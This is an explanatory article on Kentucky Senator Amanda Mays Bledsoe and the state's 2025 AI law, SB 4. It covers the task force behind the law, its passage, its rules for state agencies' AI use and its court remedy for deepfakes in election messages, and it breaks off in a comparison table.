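# Kentucky Senator Amanda Mays Bledsoe and the State's 2025 AI Governance Law

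## Bledsoe, the AI task force and the passage of Senate Bill 4

Amanda Mays Bledsoe, a Republican state senator from Lexington, Kentucky, was the lead sponsor of Senate Bill 4 (SB 4), a 2025 state law on artificial intelligence (AI). SB 4 directs the Commonwealth Office of Technology (COT), which runs information technology for Kentucky's executive branch, to set standards for the AI that state agencies use and to create an AI Governance Committee for that purpose. It also lets candidates sue the sponsor of an election message that contains an undisclosed deepfake, meaning realistic but false audio or video of an identifiable person.

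Bledsoe has represented the 12th Senate District since January 2023. The district covers Boyle, Mercer and Woodford counties and part of Fayette County, which includes Lexington. Before that she spent eight years on Lexington's city council and chaired its budget committee, according to Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Sen. Amanda Mays Bledsoe recognized as one of Kentucky's most notable women* (2024). She had also worked as a policy analyst for the Council of State Governments, an association that serves state officials, and taught homeland security and emergency management as an adjunct. She became vice chair of the Senate's budget committee in her first session and, in an interview for WEKU's *Making the legislative transition from Lexington city government to state government* (2023), attributed this partly to her council experience. By the end of 2024 she was also vice chair of the Families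 and Children Committee and a member of the State and Local Government Committee, which would take up SB 4.

Little in that career concerned technology. She came to AI policy through election legislation. In the 2024 session, she and Sen. Reginald Thomas, a Lexington Democrat, introduced a bill against deceptive deepfakes in campaigns, which passed the Senate but died in the House. That June, Senate President Robert Stivers named her co-chair of a new task force on AI. In a statement published in The Advocate-Messenger's *Senator Bledsoe appointed to Artificial Intelligence task force* (2024), she said the technology had "immense potential to enhance government services" but that people had "understandable concerns" about it.

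### The 2024 task force

House Concurrent Resolution 38, which set up a study and changed no law, gave the task force its mandate. Kentucky General Assembly's *Kentucky House Bill HCR38* (2024) directed the Legislative Research Commission, the legislature's administrative arm, to create the panel. Members were to identify AI applications that could improve state agencies' operations and procurement, and to recommend any legislation needed to protect consumers in the public and private sectors. Their work included studying other states' systems, finding out which Kentucky agencies already used AI, and gathering information from businesses and the federal government. The deadline was 1 December 2024.

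Rep. Josh Bray, a Republican from Mount Vernon, co-chaired the panel with Bledsoe. The resolution called for four members from each chamber, including one from each chamber's minority party, though attendance in October ran to four senators and five representatives. The panel met six times between 9 July and 13 November. The files on the legislature's page for the Kentucky General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* include presentations from Amazon, Salesforce and the national association of state chief information officers. The September meeting dealt with health care, and the Cabinet for Health and Family Services described its own use of AI there. (Kentucky calls its executive departments cabinets.)

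The Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Minutes of the 4th Meeting of the 2024 Interim* (2024) record testimony on 8 October that ranged from election law to superintelligence. Secretary of State Michael Adams, who oversees Kentucky's elections, asked for a law against impersonating election officials. Bledsoe pressed him on whether such a law would survive in court. Adams thought a rule on impersonating public officials would easily survive, especially if it required a disclaimer, and added that limits on speech close to an election may stand a better chance of being upheld. SB 4 uses both a disclaimer and a time limit. A conspicuous disclosure defeats a candidate's claim, which can cover only messages sent within 45 days before an election.

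Two officials from the Transportation Cabinet followed. One, Drew Clark, described a chatbot that answers questions about driver and vehicle licences, and a plan to use AI to find and grade road defects in images from vehicle-mounted sensors. Clark said the aim was to give staff better tools, not to replace them. Bledsoe later took a similar position on SB 4.

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, told Bledsoe that people could not control advanced AI systems indefinitely, and advised lawmakers not to permit such systems until scientists agreed that the safety problems had been solved. He thought Kentucky could lead by passing a bill like the one on the most advanced models that California's governor had just vetoed. The panel's final list has no limit on advanced systems. The closest it came was a finding that people were worried about the lack of AI safety legislation.

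### From recommendations to a bill

At its last meeting, on 13 November 2024, the task force adopted a memo with seven findings and 11 recommendations. It found, in general terms, that both sectors already use AI, that some health-care systems have proved useful, and that concerns remain. The recommendations are more specific. The table compares them, as they appear in the Kentucky House Majority Caucus's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force shares findings and recommendations for responsible implementation* (2024), with what the legislature enacted four months later.

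| No. | Recommendation | In SB 4? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy standards for the state's own use of AI, covering ethics, approval, disclosure, vendor risk and citizens' data | Yes; the larger part of the law |
| 2 | Urge the federal government to regulate AI | No; Bledsoe made the appeal in public statements |
| 3 | Have legislative staff supply a definition of AI | Yes, in substance; the law itself defines the terms |
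| 4 | Legislation to protect the integrity of elections | Yes; the court claim over deepfakes |
| 5 | A study of how employers' AI training could count towards degrees | No |
| 6 | Attorney general to check health-care rules for gaps in patient privacy | No |
| 7 | Attorney general to review the law on individual likeness | No |
| 8 | One-time money for AI research centres | No |
| 9 | Disclosure when people communicate with chatbots | In part; state bodies must disclose some uses of AI, but private firms need not |
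| 10 | AI governance plans at infrastructure providers | No |
| 11 | Enough generating capacity for rising electricity demand | No |

A year later Horsley (2025), a reporter for the Kentucky Lantern, wrote that several of these recommendations had become law under Bledsoe's sponsorship. SB 4 accounts for three, plus part of the one on chatbots. The number is small partly because most of the others were requests to the attorney general, colleges, infrastructure companies or Washington, not proposals for bills. Horsley (2024) reported in *KY lawmakers wrap up their first examination of artificial intelligence* that Bledsoe had argued for holding back on individual likeness. She told the panel that court challenges would shape that area anyway, so it made sense to wait for them instead of "trying to legislate in the front end".

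At the same meeting, Rep. Pamela Stevenson, a Louisville Democrat who voted for SB 4, raised a problem with relying on labels. She said experts had told members that they often could not tell whether AI had made something, and that the only solution they offered was for companies to label their own products, "but the crooks don't". The bill's election provisions still depend on disclosure, but they add a legal risk for leaving it out.

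In *Kentucky legislature AI Task Force co-chair discusses artificial intelligence's evolving challenges*, McGary (2024) reports that Bray called defining AI one of the co-chairs' most important and difficult tasks, because rudimentary forms such as predictive text and spell check had existed for years before models that generate images and video. *Kentucky Senate Bill SB4* (Kentucky General Assembly, 2025), in the version that the Senate passed, defined AI broadly. It covered technologies that let machines do work that normally requires human intelligence or oversight, as well as those that learn from experience. Read literally, that could include quite simple software. In an interview for the University of Kentucky's *Behind the Blue* (2026), Bledsoe said that "AI is not spellcheck" and that the law targeted higher-risk tools that affect decisions, not every minor use.

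SB 4 grew out of a legislative staff study as well as the task force. In March 2024 the Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee asked its staff to examine how executive agencies were using AI. A co-chair of the committee, Sen. Brandon Storm, a Republican from London, Kentucky, later co-sponsored SB 4. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Executive Branch Use Of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, published that October, found that Kentucky had no statewide AI policy or inventory of AI systems, and that only the Cabinet for Health and Family Services had written its own AI policy. The staff compiled a preliminary inventory of 38 systems and found that the cabinets could audit half of them. One system in the inventory, listed in the slides for the Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee's *Executive Branch Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2024),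 was an Amazon product that takes calls and chat messages from people claiming unemployment insurance.

Unlike the task force's memo, the report named the statutes to change. It suggested adding definitions to section 42.722 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes and new duties for COT to section 42.726. SB 4 amends both sections. The oversight staff therefore seem to have shaped the agency half of the bill at least as much as the task force did, although Bledsoe's press releases mention only the task force.

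COT had argued against part of this plan. In the Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee's *Agency Response to Confidential Draft Recommendations* (2024), it agreed that AI policies were needed but opposed a new statutory duty to issue regulations. It said that section 42.726 already gave it enough authority, and that it normally used this authority through policies on its website, which bind only state bodies. It doubted that any statutory definition could keep pace with the technology, and it wanted software that would track applications in real time instead of a yearly inventory.

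The legislature mostly departed from COT's position. SB 4 defines AI in statute, orders COT to issue administrative regulations and makes it report every year on the AI in use. Requiring regulations matters because in Kentucky they go through public comment and legislative review, while an agency can change a policy on its website without either. The law does match COT's earlier warning that listing certain systems in an inventory would be unwise for security reasons. The codified text at FindLaw exempts information whose disclosure would create a security risk.

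### Bledsoe's case for the bill

Timing was central to Bledsoe's argument on the Senate floor on 28 February 2025. "We need to establish clear guidelines now", she told colleagues, since keeping up with the technology would be a challenge in any case. She called the bill "a critical first step". Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky Senate passes bill that would regulate the state government's use* (2025) also reports her view that AI was a powerful tool that should help officials work and make decisions, but that it "should never become a crutch" and "must not replace" human decision-making.

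Bledsoe had prepared these lines in advance. Nearly all of them appear in a press release of 18 February, Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Bledsoe Introduces the Right of Publicity Act* (2025), which announces SB 4 under another bill's headline. The caucus noted at the end of that release that it had produced the text with AI assistance, under human review. It included the same note in its release on the Senate vote, *Senate Passes Bledsoe's Bill Establishing an AI Framework for State Government* (2025). AI may therefore have written some of the phrasing in the written statements, although Bledsoe adopted much of it by repeating it to the Senate.

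Bledsoe's other remarks appear only in the releases. On the day of the Senate vote, she described SB 4 as "a great start within our public sector" and asked Congress to act on private business. After final passage, she again called the bill a first step and said lawmakers "must remain vigilant in refining and adapting our policies" (Kentucky Senate Republicans, *Bledsoe's Bill Establishing AI Framework for State Government and Promoting Innovation, Accountability*, 2025).

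In these statements, Bledsoe did not point to any Kentucky agency whose AI had harmed someone. Her argument was precautionary, which fits the oversight staff's finding that AI had so far made only a minor difference to Kentucky's government but that this was already changing.

### Five weeks in the legislature

Bledsoe introduced SB 4 on 18 February 2025, with Storm as co-sponsor. Bray filed a mirror bill, House Bill 672, so that each chamber had its own version to work on. The House bill went to the State Government Committee on 26 February and did not advance further, according to the entry for the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to protection of information and declaring an emergency* (2025). The Senate's State and Local Government Committee reported SB 4 favourably the same day.

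The Senate passed the bill on 28 February by 30 votes to 3. Sen. Gex Williams, a Republican from Verona, supported much of it but objected to the election provisions on free-speech grounds. He filed an amendment to delete them, but they stayed in the bill. Williams voted against it, as did senators Rawlings and Reed (Kentucky General Assembly, 2025). He had served on the task force and was one of nine members present at its October meeting. The other eight, from both parties, all voted for SB 4.

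In the House, the bill went to the Small Business and Information Technology Committee, which reported a substitute on 12 March. Adams testified for the bill beside Bledsoe at a House committee hearing. The substitute added and revised definitions and protected trade secrets. It also seems to have narrowed the duty to disclose. In the Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 4* (2025), the summary of the introduced bill refers to public disclosure of "any use" of AI, while the summary of the enacted version refers to disclosure "in certain circumstances". The House substitute is the only recorded change that lawmakers adopted between the two versions.

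The House passed this version by 86 votes to 10 on the morning of 13 March. The ten opponents were Representatives Calloway, Decker, Doan, Holloway, Maddox, Massaroni, Proctor, Rabourn, Roberts and Tackett Laferty. Because the House had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed that afternoon by 33 votes to 4. Sen. Funke Frommeyer, who had voted for the bill in February, joined the three earlier opponents. The five senators who had missed the first vote, including Stivers, all voted yes.

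Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, signed SB 4 on 24 March 2025, 34 days after its introduction. *Kentucky Enacts Far-Reaching Bill on State Use of AI*, published by the legal newsletter Byte Back, describes it as standing out because it was a Republican-led bill in a year when Republicans were pushing to deregulate AI. An emergency clause put the law into force at once. Ordinary Kentucky acts take effect ninety days after the session ends, which would have left COT only days to meet the 1 July deadline that Bledsoe had announced for regulations when she introduced the bill.

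## The rules for state agencies that use AI

The first three of SB 4's six sections govern state agencies. Section 1 defines the terms, Section 2 adds AI policy to COT's list of duties, and Section 3 contains most of the rules. The law lets agencies use high-risk AI systems on certain conditions, but COT's own AI policy, which took effect on 6 October 2025, bars agencies from using them unless COT approves an exception.

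Suppose a state agency that pays benefits wants to use two AI tools. One scores each application for how likely the applicant is to be ineligible, and caseworkers see the score before they decide. The other only sorts incoming documents, such as pay stubs and leases, into separate folders.

### Which systems count

The agency must first work out whether each tool is generative, high-risk, both or neither. Before SB 4, Kentucky's cabinets did not share a definition of AI. The Kentucky Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee's *Executive Branch Use of AI Systems* (2024) recommended that COT supply one by regulation, but lawmakers wrote it into statute. The House narrowed the Senate's broad wording, so that "artificial intelligence" now means machine learning and related technologies that train statistical models on data. The narrower wording has limited effect because most of the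 duties apply to an "artificial intelligence system". The Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for KRS 42.720 to 42.742* defines that term as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Both of the agency's tools would probably qualify. A program that applies fixed eligibility rules probably would not, though the meaning of "infers" is open to dispute.

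A system is generative if it can produce synthetic text, images, audio or video and the agency uses it to do so. Any service that incorporates generative AI also counts, including ordinary office software with a built-in writing assistant.

The test for high-risk systems depends on what the agency is deciding. A consequential decision is one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a citizen or business gets a service, or on its cost or terms. A system that makes such a decision, or is a substantial factor in making it, is high-risk unless one of four exceptions applies. The exceptions, whose wording is close to that of the EU's AI Act, are for systems intended to:

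- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing human judgement unless a person reviews the result;
- perform a preparatory task in an assessment relevant to a consequential decision.

The document sorter fits the first exception. The scoring tool is harder to classify. Refusing benefits is a consequential decision, and if caseworkers usually follow the score, it is a substantial factor. The agency could reply that scoring is only preparatory because a person makes the decision. But that reading would exempt almost any tool that stops short of the final decision, leaving the words "substantial factor" with little effect. The scoring tool is probably high-risk, but the statute defines neither "substantial factor" nor "preparatory."

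The exceptions also depend on a system's purpose rather than the harm its errors can do. If the sorter misfiles a pay stub and a caseworker then refuses the application for lack of proof of income, the applicant loses the benefit, but the sorter still falls outside the high-risk rules.

The law's definition of "artificial intelligence system" is incomplete. The codified section 42.722 excludes a system used for development, prototyping and research "before such artificial intelligence system", and the clause ends there, as it does in the enrolled bill. The parallel definition of a general-purpose model ends with "is released on the market", so the drafters probably meant something similar here. An agency that runs a pilot on real applications cannot tell from the current text when the exclusion ends. COT copied the incomplete clause into its own policy.

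### Review, approval and the AI registry

Agencies must submit their generative and high-risk AI systems for review. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*, the codified form of Section 3, requires the committee to develop an approval process that records each application, its use case and the reasons for the decision. The committee's policies must also require agencies to keep complete documentation of their AI models and make it available for inspection. COT must ensure that agencies put only necessary data into AI systems, restrict access to personal data and set a retention period for it.

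COT's executive director must consider and document at least five matters:

- how the system will not result in unlawful discrimination;
- how AI will benefit Kentuckians and serve the agency's objectives;
- how much human oversight the system needs;
- the risks to security, privacy, health and safety, and a plan to mitigate them;
- how the state will control its data and keep it secure and accurate.

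The law does not state that the director must do this for every system, but its reporting rules refer to outside developers "submitted for review" under the same subsection, which suggests that reviews happen case by case. For the scoring tool, discrimination would be the hardest of the five to assess. Assessing it properly would require evidence on whether the tool wrongly flags some groups more often than others. SB 4 does not expressly require such a test before approval, and it sets no threshold at which the director must refuse.

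The committee must list generative and high-risk systems in the AI registry. The scoring tool would therefore be included, but the sorter, which is neither, could be left out. The rules on yearly reports are worded more broadly and describe the registry as covering the AI "utilized in state government". COT could reasonably report quite different totals depending on which wording it followed. Unless it said which one it used, a future count would be hard to compare with the 38 systems in the oversight staff's 2024 inventory.

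COT must send a report to the Legislative Research Commission and the Interim Joint Committee on State Government by 1 December each year. The report must cover the registry, the applications COT received, its decisions and reasons, and the outside companies it reviewed. Each agency must also tell COT where it could use generative or high-risk AI and describe the benefits and risks, so agencies have to look for new uses of AI as well as account for existing ones. SB 4 does not require COT to publish the registry or the reports.

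### Risk management and ISO/IEC 42001

A high-risk system may not make a consequential decision until a risk management policy and programme are in place. The policy must set out the programme's principles, processes and staff, and it must identify, mitigate and document possible bias. It must also account for the agency's size, the system's purpose, and the sensitivity and volume of the data.

Under SB 4, the benchmark for these policies is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. It also assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, selects controls, audits its own work and corrects problems. The standard does not set performance requirements for AI models,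 such as a maximum error rate, so an agency that follows it would still have to judge whether the scoring tool was accurate enough to use. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but SB 4 does not require certification.

The law is stricter with the AI Governance Committee than with agencies. The committee's policy standards must adhere to the latest version of ISO/IEC 42001, while an agency's risk management policy may instead follow another nationally or internationally recognised framework. The obvious choice is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Because the law refers to the "latest version" of ISO/IEC 42001, Kentucky's benchmark can change when the standards bodies revise that standard, without a vote of the legislature.

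The Commonwealth Office of Technology's policy *CIO-126* (2025), which took effect that October, lists the NIST framework as a reference but does not mention ISO/IEC 42001. The policy could still meet the ISO standard, but readers cannot check this from CIO-126 itself.

CIO-126 also leaves much of the statute's risk management process unused for now, because its first rule is that "State agencies may not use high-risk artificial intelligence systems". The agency would have to drop the scoring tool or ask for an exception, and the policy gives no criteria for granting one. A ban may be a sensible temporary measure while COT builds its capacity to review such systems. But it makes classification more important, because calling a tool "preparatory" can now determine whether an agency may use it at all, rather than just saving the agency some paperwork, as it does under the statute.

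Other parts of the policy seem to assume that AI will still play some role in consequential decisions. Agencies must document their safeguards against bias whenever it does. Those rules can apply to tools that contribute too little to be a substantial factor, tools within the four exceptions, and any high-risk system for which COT has made an exception.

### Human review, disclaimers and appeals

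Under SB 4, the committee must require human review and intervention according to the use case and the risk, but it need not require them for every use. CIO-126 is stricter and bars agencies from making any consequential decision without human review. It also requires a person to check the output of generative AI before anyone acts on it or releases it. Staff may not use that output verbatim, rely on it for final decisions or issue official statements with it.

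These rules suit an employee who drafts a letter with AI, but they fit a public chatbot badly because nobody can review each answer before the user reads it. If the Transportation Cabinet's chatbot for licence questions uses generative AI, it seems to need an exception. CIO-126 also requires agencies to adopt procedures "sufficient to ensure" that no system contains factual errors, which no procedure can guarantee with current generative models.

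The duty to notify the public is the broadest in the law. An agency must give a "clear and conspicuous disclaimer" when it uses AI:

- to make any decision about an individual citizen or business;
- in any process, or to produce materials, to inform a decision or create an output;
- to produce information that citizens and businesses can access.

The disclaimer requirement applies whether or not a system is generative or high-risk, so even the document sorter would probably need a disclaimer. The House's apparent narrowing of the duty therefore changed little in practice. Bledsoe later said that the law targeted higher-risk tools, which fairly describes its risk management rules but not the disclaimer requirement. The drawback of such a broad requirement is that if agencies put the same notice on everything, applicants cannot tell whether AI sorted the mail or influenced the outcome.

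When an AI system "makes external decisions related to citizens", the agency must also disclose how it used AI and how far people were involved, and must offer ways to appeal a consequential decision. SB 4 does not create an appeals body, set a deadline or require a person to decide the case afresh. An agency could also argue that these duties do not apply when a caseworker signs a refusal based on an AI tool's score, because the caseworker, not the tool, "makes" the decision.

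CIO-126 partly closes that gap, since its duties to explain apply wherever AI is "utilized to render any decision". But its appeal requirement is narrower than the statute's. It covers only consequential decisions that involved generative AI, and a tool that produces a score is predictive, not generative. Benefit programmes usually have their own hearings, so the applicant could probably appeal there. To use the appeal right in SB 4, however, the applicant would have to rely on the statute rather than COT's policy.

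The enacted law's exception to all of these disclosure requirements covers trade secrets, security risks and "confidential or proprietary information about the design or use" of an AI system. The law does not define what is confidential or specify who decides. Even on a broad reading of the exception, the agency would still have to tell applicants that it used AI, what part a person played and how to appeal, because none of that information belongs to a vendor. The exception most limits explanations of how a system works, so an applicant might never learn which facts raised the score.

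That exception is hard to reconcile with another rule, which requires disclaimers to include information about how outside companies' products work, such as system cards (documents in which developers describe their systems). Agencies can pass on what a developer already publishes, but anything more may depend on the contract. The exception also covers more than disclosure to the public, so a vendor might invoke it against COT's own reviewers. COT can still insist on access as a condition of doing business, because the exception removes a legal duty to disclose but does not forbid disclosure. CIO-126 already uses contracts in a similar way, requiring vendors to disclose in writing every use of generative AI in their work for the state.

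### Who must comply, and what enforces the rules

Under Section 3, the committee governs AI in "state departments, state agencies, and state administrative bodies", but its policies on documentation and human review apply to any body that "utilizes and accesses" the state's information technology and infrastructure. The duty to give disclaimers has no such condition, so a state body that ran entirely on its own systems might not be covered by those policies but still have to give the public a disclaimer.

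The Kentucky General Assembly's *Roles, duties, and permissible activities for Commonwealth Office of Technology* leaves several important bodies outside COT's role in running infrastructure, including agencies led by statewide elected officials, the nine public universities and colleges, the retirement systems, the Kentucky Housing Corporation and the Higher Education Assistance Authority. Some of them decide who gets a pension, housing help or student aid, the kind of decisions SB 4 treats as consequential. The list does not exempt them from COT's separate duty to set AI standards, but it makes it less certain that they use the state's infrastructure in the sense Section 3 requires.

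COT's own policy, CIO-126, covers all executive branch agencies, plus bodies outside the executive branch that use COT-managed infrastructure or services. It also applies to contractors and volunteers. As worded, it would bind the attorney general's office, which is part of the executive branch but answers to an elected official rather than the governor. It probably would not cover a university with its own network.

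SB 4 defines consequential decisions by their effect on a "citizen or business" but does not define "citizen." Read literally, the definition leaves out decisions about residents who are not US citizens, even if the same tool scores applications from both groups. The legislature may well have meant all residents.

Sections 1 to 3 contain no fine and give nobody a right to sue. COT enforces the rules mainly by granting or withholding approval, and its executive director can separately refuse to let a large or complex IT project begin. Under CIO-126, each agency enforces the policy among its own staff, with penalties up to dismissal, and COT may charge an agency for fixing a breach. Lawmakers can question officials about the yearly report. An applicant whom the scoring tool treated unfairly would have to use the programme's own appeals or existing discrimination law. A missing disclaimer would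 not by itself give that person a claim under SB 4.

All of these checks depend on agencies recognising and declaring their AI. If an agency buys software without noticing that it contains an AI feature, COT won't be asked to approve the feature and the legislature won't be told about it. The real-time tracking software that COT had wanted would have addressed this weakness more directly than a yearly report.

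### What COT has done

In November 2025, *Report of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (Mays Bledsoe and Bray, 2025) reported that COT had set up the AI Governance Committee and expected to finalise its AI policies soon. CIO-126 had already been in force for five weeks by then, so the report was probably repeating what COT had told the second task force in June. One of the report's recommendations is to consider changes to "the AI acceptable use policy for all state agencies", but it doesn't specify any.

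There is less evidence on the regulations. The enacted law gave COT until 1 December 2025 to issue them, five months later than Bledsoe had first announced. In late November 2026, almost a year after that deadline, no AI regulation from COT was pending. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Proposed Regulations* listed only a purchasing manual under Title 200, the part of the state's regulations named for COT's parent department, the Finance and Administration Cabinet. The General Assembly's *Title 200*, a list of the chapters under that title, shows none devoted to AI. This does not prove that COT missed the deadline, because it could have adopted a rule earlier and placed it in the chapter on general administration. But the only detailed rules that are readily visible are in a policy, which is the form COT had preferred from the start.

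The first two yearly reports from the Commonwealth Office of Technology (COT), due on 1 December 2025 and 1 December 2026, do not appear to be public. Nor does any count of the systems in the AI registry. COT may have sent both reports to lawmakers on time, but without public copies, outsiders cannot tell how many systems it has approved or refused, or whether it has let any agency use a high-risk one.

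The legislature changed COT's duties in 2026 but not its AI role. House Bill 314, in force since 10 March 2026, gave COT the work of the Kentucky Communications Network Authority, the state's broadband body. The amended section 42.726 keeps COT's duty to set AI standards. It also keeps COT's name, although the Kentucky General Assembly's *Index Heading* (2026) mentions a "Kentucky Office of Information Technology" in its entry for a bill on Medicaid data. Section 42.731, which contains the main rules for agencies, had no amendments as of May 2026.

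## The court remedy for deepfakes in election messages

Sections 4 and 5 of SB 4 began as Senate Bill 131, which Bledsoe and Sen. Reginald Thomas introduced in January 2024. The bill would have let candidates sue over faked images, audio or video of themselves in election messages, and a court could have banned publication and awarded damages. It reached a committee vote a few weeks after a robocall in New Hampshire mimicked President Joe Biden's voice, as WUKY (2024) reported.

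Bledsoe told WEKU (2024) that the bill gave candidates "some tools" to go to court. She did not expect it to stop every fake, but hoped the prospect of a court case would make people think twice. The station noted that the bill left out independent "dark money" groups, and that Sen. Gex Williams cast the only vote against it in committee. According to the Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 131* (2024), the full Senate passed it 37–0 on 23 February. The House sent it to its elections committee on 7 March and took no further action. SB 4 revived most of the text a year later, and the House then cut much of it back.

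### How a case would work

Suppose a woman is running for county judge-executive, the top elected post in a Kentucky county. Thirty days before the November election, local radio stations play an advertisement in which she appears to promise to close the county's ambulance service. She never said this, and her opponent's campaign made the clip with voice-cloning software and paid for the airtime.

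She can sue only if the advertisement is an electioneering communication. Under the Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for chapter*, such a message must be sent electronically, which includes radio, television, the internet, electronic billboards and calls to people's homes. It must also unambiguously refer to a candidate or ballot measure, go out within 45 days before a primary or regular election, and reach voters in that contest. The radio advertisement meets all these conditions. A printed flyer with the same false quotation would not qualify, nor would a message sent before a special election.

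The clip must also be synthetic media, meaning a realistic but false audio or video recording that someone intentionally manipulated with "generative adversarial network techniques". It must show an identifiable person, without that person's consent, doing or saying something that did not happen. It must give a reasonable person a fundamentally different impression than the unaltered original would.

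Only a candidate whose own appearance, actions or speech the message alters may sue. Voters cannot sue, nor can a celebrity whose endorsement a campaign has faked. The defendant is the sponsor, meaning the original source of the money for the message, even if an agent made the payment. Candidates must file in the circuit court, Kentucky's main trial court, in the county where they live.

In court, the candidate must prove the use of synthetic media by clear and convincing evidence. This standard is higher than the usual civil test of "more likely than not" but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Her own denial might not be enough. Forensic analysis or files from the opponent's computers could settle the matter, but both take time, and she has 30 days. The statute encourages courts to decide these cases quickly but sets no deadline.

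If she wins in court, the judge can order the sponsor to add a clear and conspicuous disclosure that listeners are likely to notice. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Action against use of synthetic media in electioneering communication*, the codified form of Section 5, does not provide for damages or an order to take the clip off the air, so the opponent could keep running it with a label. If the advertisement has finished its run, a label does nothing for the people who heard it. The remedy is therefore more useful against a message that a campaign plans to repeat for weeks than against one released the night before the vote.

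The judge may also make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. This could help a candidate with little money, but she risks paying her opponent's fees if she cannot prove that the clip is fake. The statute does not prevent her from seeking other remedies, such as damages for defamation.

A sponsor who ignores the court's order faces the penalties that Kentucky's campaign finance law sets for breaking its rules on identifying political advertisers. Section 5 has no penalty for running the clip unlabelled before the order. In practice, a candidate has to sue before anyone must disclose AI-generated content in political messages, although Kentucky Senate Republicans described the bill as "requiring disclosure" of it.

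The opponent's campaign could have avoided liability by labelling the clip from the start, since adequate disclosure is a complete defence. The law does not prescribe the disclosure's wording, size or length. Defendants normally have to prove a defence. But the definition of synthetic media also excludes labelled content, and the candidate has to prove that the clip is synthetic media, so the opponent could argue that she must also prove it had no proper label.

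### Broadcasters and platforms

A medium that carries an election message, such as a radio station, is generally not liable for it. It can be liable if it intentionally removes a disclosure and does not restore it when notified, or if it turns a message into synthetic media itself. These exceptions do not apply when a licensed broadcaster carries a message subject to section 315 of the federal Communications Act, which bars stations from censoring candidates' own advertisements.

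The provisions on media conflict. The general rule makes a medium liable only for failing to follow a court order, but another provision makes it liable for removing labels or altering content. The version the Senate passed did not have this conflict, because its general rule referred to the exceptions for removal and alteration. The House added the penalty for disobeying a court order and, probably by mistake, changed the general rule to refer to that penalty instead.

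Online platforms have even more protection. The statute allows them to be held liable over court orders, but it preserves their immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post.

Lawmakers have since narrowed broadcasters' liability further. The Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 757* (2026), a wide-ranging revenue act, amended Section 5 so that a medium that changes a message's content is liable only if it intends to deceive or mislead. A station that distorted a candidate's words while using AI to clean up or translate a recording would now have a better defence. The amendment took effect on 15 July 2026, between that year's primary and general elections. It did not change what a candidate must prove against a sponsor.

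### Gaps in the definitions

The phrase "generative adversarial network" poorly fits current technology. In computer science, it means a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one to produce fakes and the other to distinguish them from real examples. Many current generators work differently. Diffusion models start from random noise and refine it step by step, while others produce a recording by predicting one small piece at a time. Some voice systems do use an adversarially trained network, but only for the last stage, which turns the model's output into sound.

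If a court used the technical meaning, the candidate would have to find out which software her opponent used and how its makers trained it. But the statute defines the term much more loosely, as any machine learning model that uses neural networks to create new data and improve its predictions. It does not mention a second network competing with the first. Courts normally follow a statute's own definition, so most modern voice cloners would probably qualify. The opponent could still argue that "adversarial" must mean something, or that a voice cloner does not "make more accurate predictions" in any ordinary sense.

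The definition has a clearer gap for fakes made without machine learning. It would not cover a recording that splices two real sentences together to reverse their meaning, or one voiced by a good impressionist, even if it fooled many voters.

The comparison with an "unaltered, original version" is also a problem. It works for a doctored recording, but the clip of the judge-executive candidate may have no original, because software can generate a whole speech from samples of a person's voice. A sympathetic judge could compare the clip with what the candidate actually said about the ambulance service, but the text does not provide for that.

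Whether a candidate can sue over a deepfake can depend on who paid for the message. The definition of an electioneering communication excludes contributions and independent expenditures, as defined in section 121.015 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes. Contributions include some advertising that supporters donate to a campaign. An independent expenditure is, broadly, money spent without coordination with any campaign on a message that expressly urges people to elect or defeat a candidate. A candidate can therefore sue over an advertisement that her opponent's campaign bought for itself, but apparently not over the same clip if an outside group independently paid for it and added "vote against her". Without those words, the group's message might be covered.

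The Kentucky General Assembly narrowed this gap slightly, perhaps without meaning to. Its *House Bill 139* (2026), which became law over the governor's veto, raised the threshold above which donated advertising counts as a contribution from $100 to $200. A supporter's $150 online advertisement would no longer be a contribution, so the deepfake rules should now apply to it.

It is unclear whether federal candidates can use this remedy. Section 5 lets a candidate for "any elected office" sue, but the message must refer to a candidate for "state, county, city, or district office" or to a ballot measure. A candidate for the US House could argue that a congressional seat is a district office. That argument is harder to make for the US Senate and the presidency, so the law probably did not cover most messages about Kentucky's 2026 race to succeed Sen. Mitch McConnell.

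### Free speech and the House's changes

Williams objected to the election provisions as a whole. According to Louisville Public Media, he called them "patently infringement" on the rights of political candidates and ordinary users of the social media site X during a Senate floor speech. His amendment to delete them did not make it into the bill, so he urged the House to fix or remove them.

Williams's example of the X user was weaker than his point about candidates. Even under the version he was debating, a candidate could sue only a sponsor, and nobody pays for an ordinary post. That protects casual speech, but it also leaves the candidate with no one to sue if an unpaid deepfake reaches a million voters. Williams had a stronger case against the remedies. At the time, the bill allowed judges to forbid publication, a form of prior restraint, which US courts are especially reluctant to permit.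 Neither that version nor the enacted law has an explicit exception for satire, though an obvious parody would not be "realistic".

Secretary of State Michael Adams answered much of this when he testified to a House committee in March. According to Kentucky Senate Republicans' summary of his testimony, the revised bill no longer let judges take down advertisements, carried no monetary penalties and left out still images. Adams argued that deciding whether an image had been manipulated could be highly subjective and lead to too many lawsuits. The same could be true of audio, which the bill still covered.

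The texts support his account and show that the House removed more than the summary mentions. The table compares the committee version of the 2024 bill (Kentucky General Assembly, *An Act relating to elections*, 2024) with SB 4 as the Senate first passed it and as enacted.

| | 2024 bill | SB 4, Senate version | SB 4 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Candidates | Candidates and election officers | Candidates |
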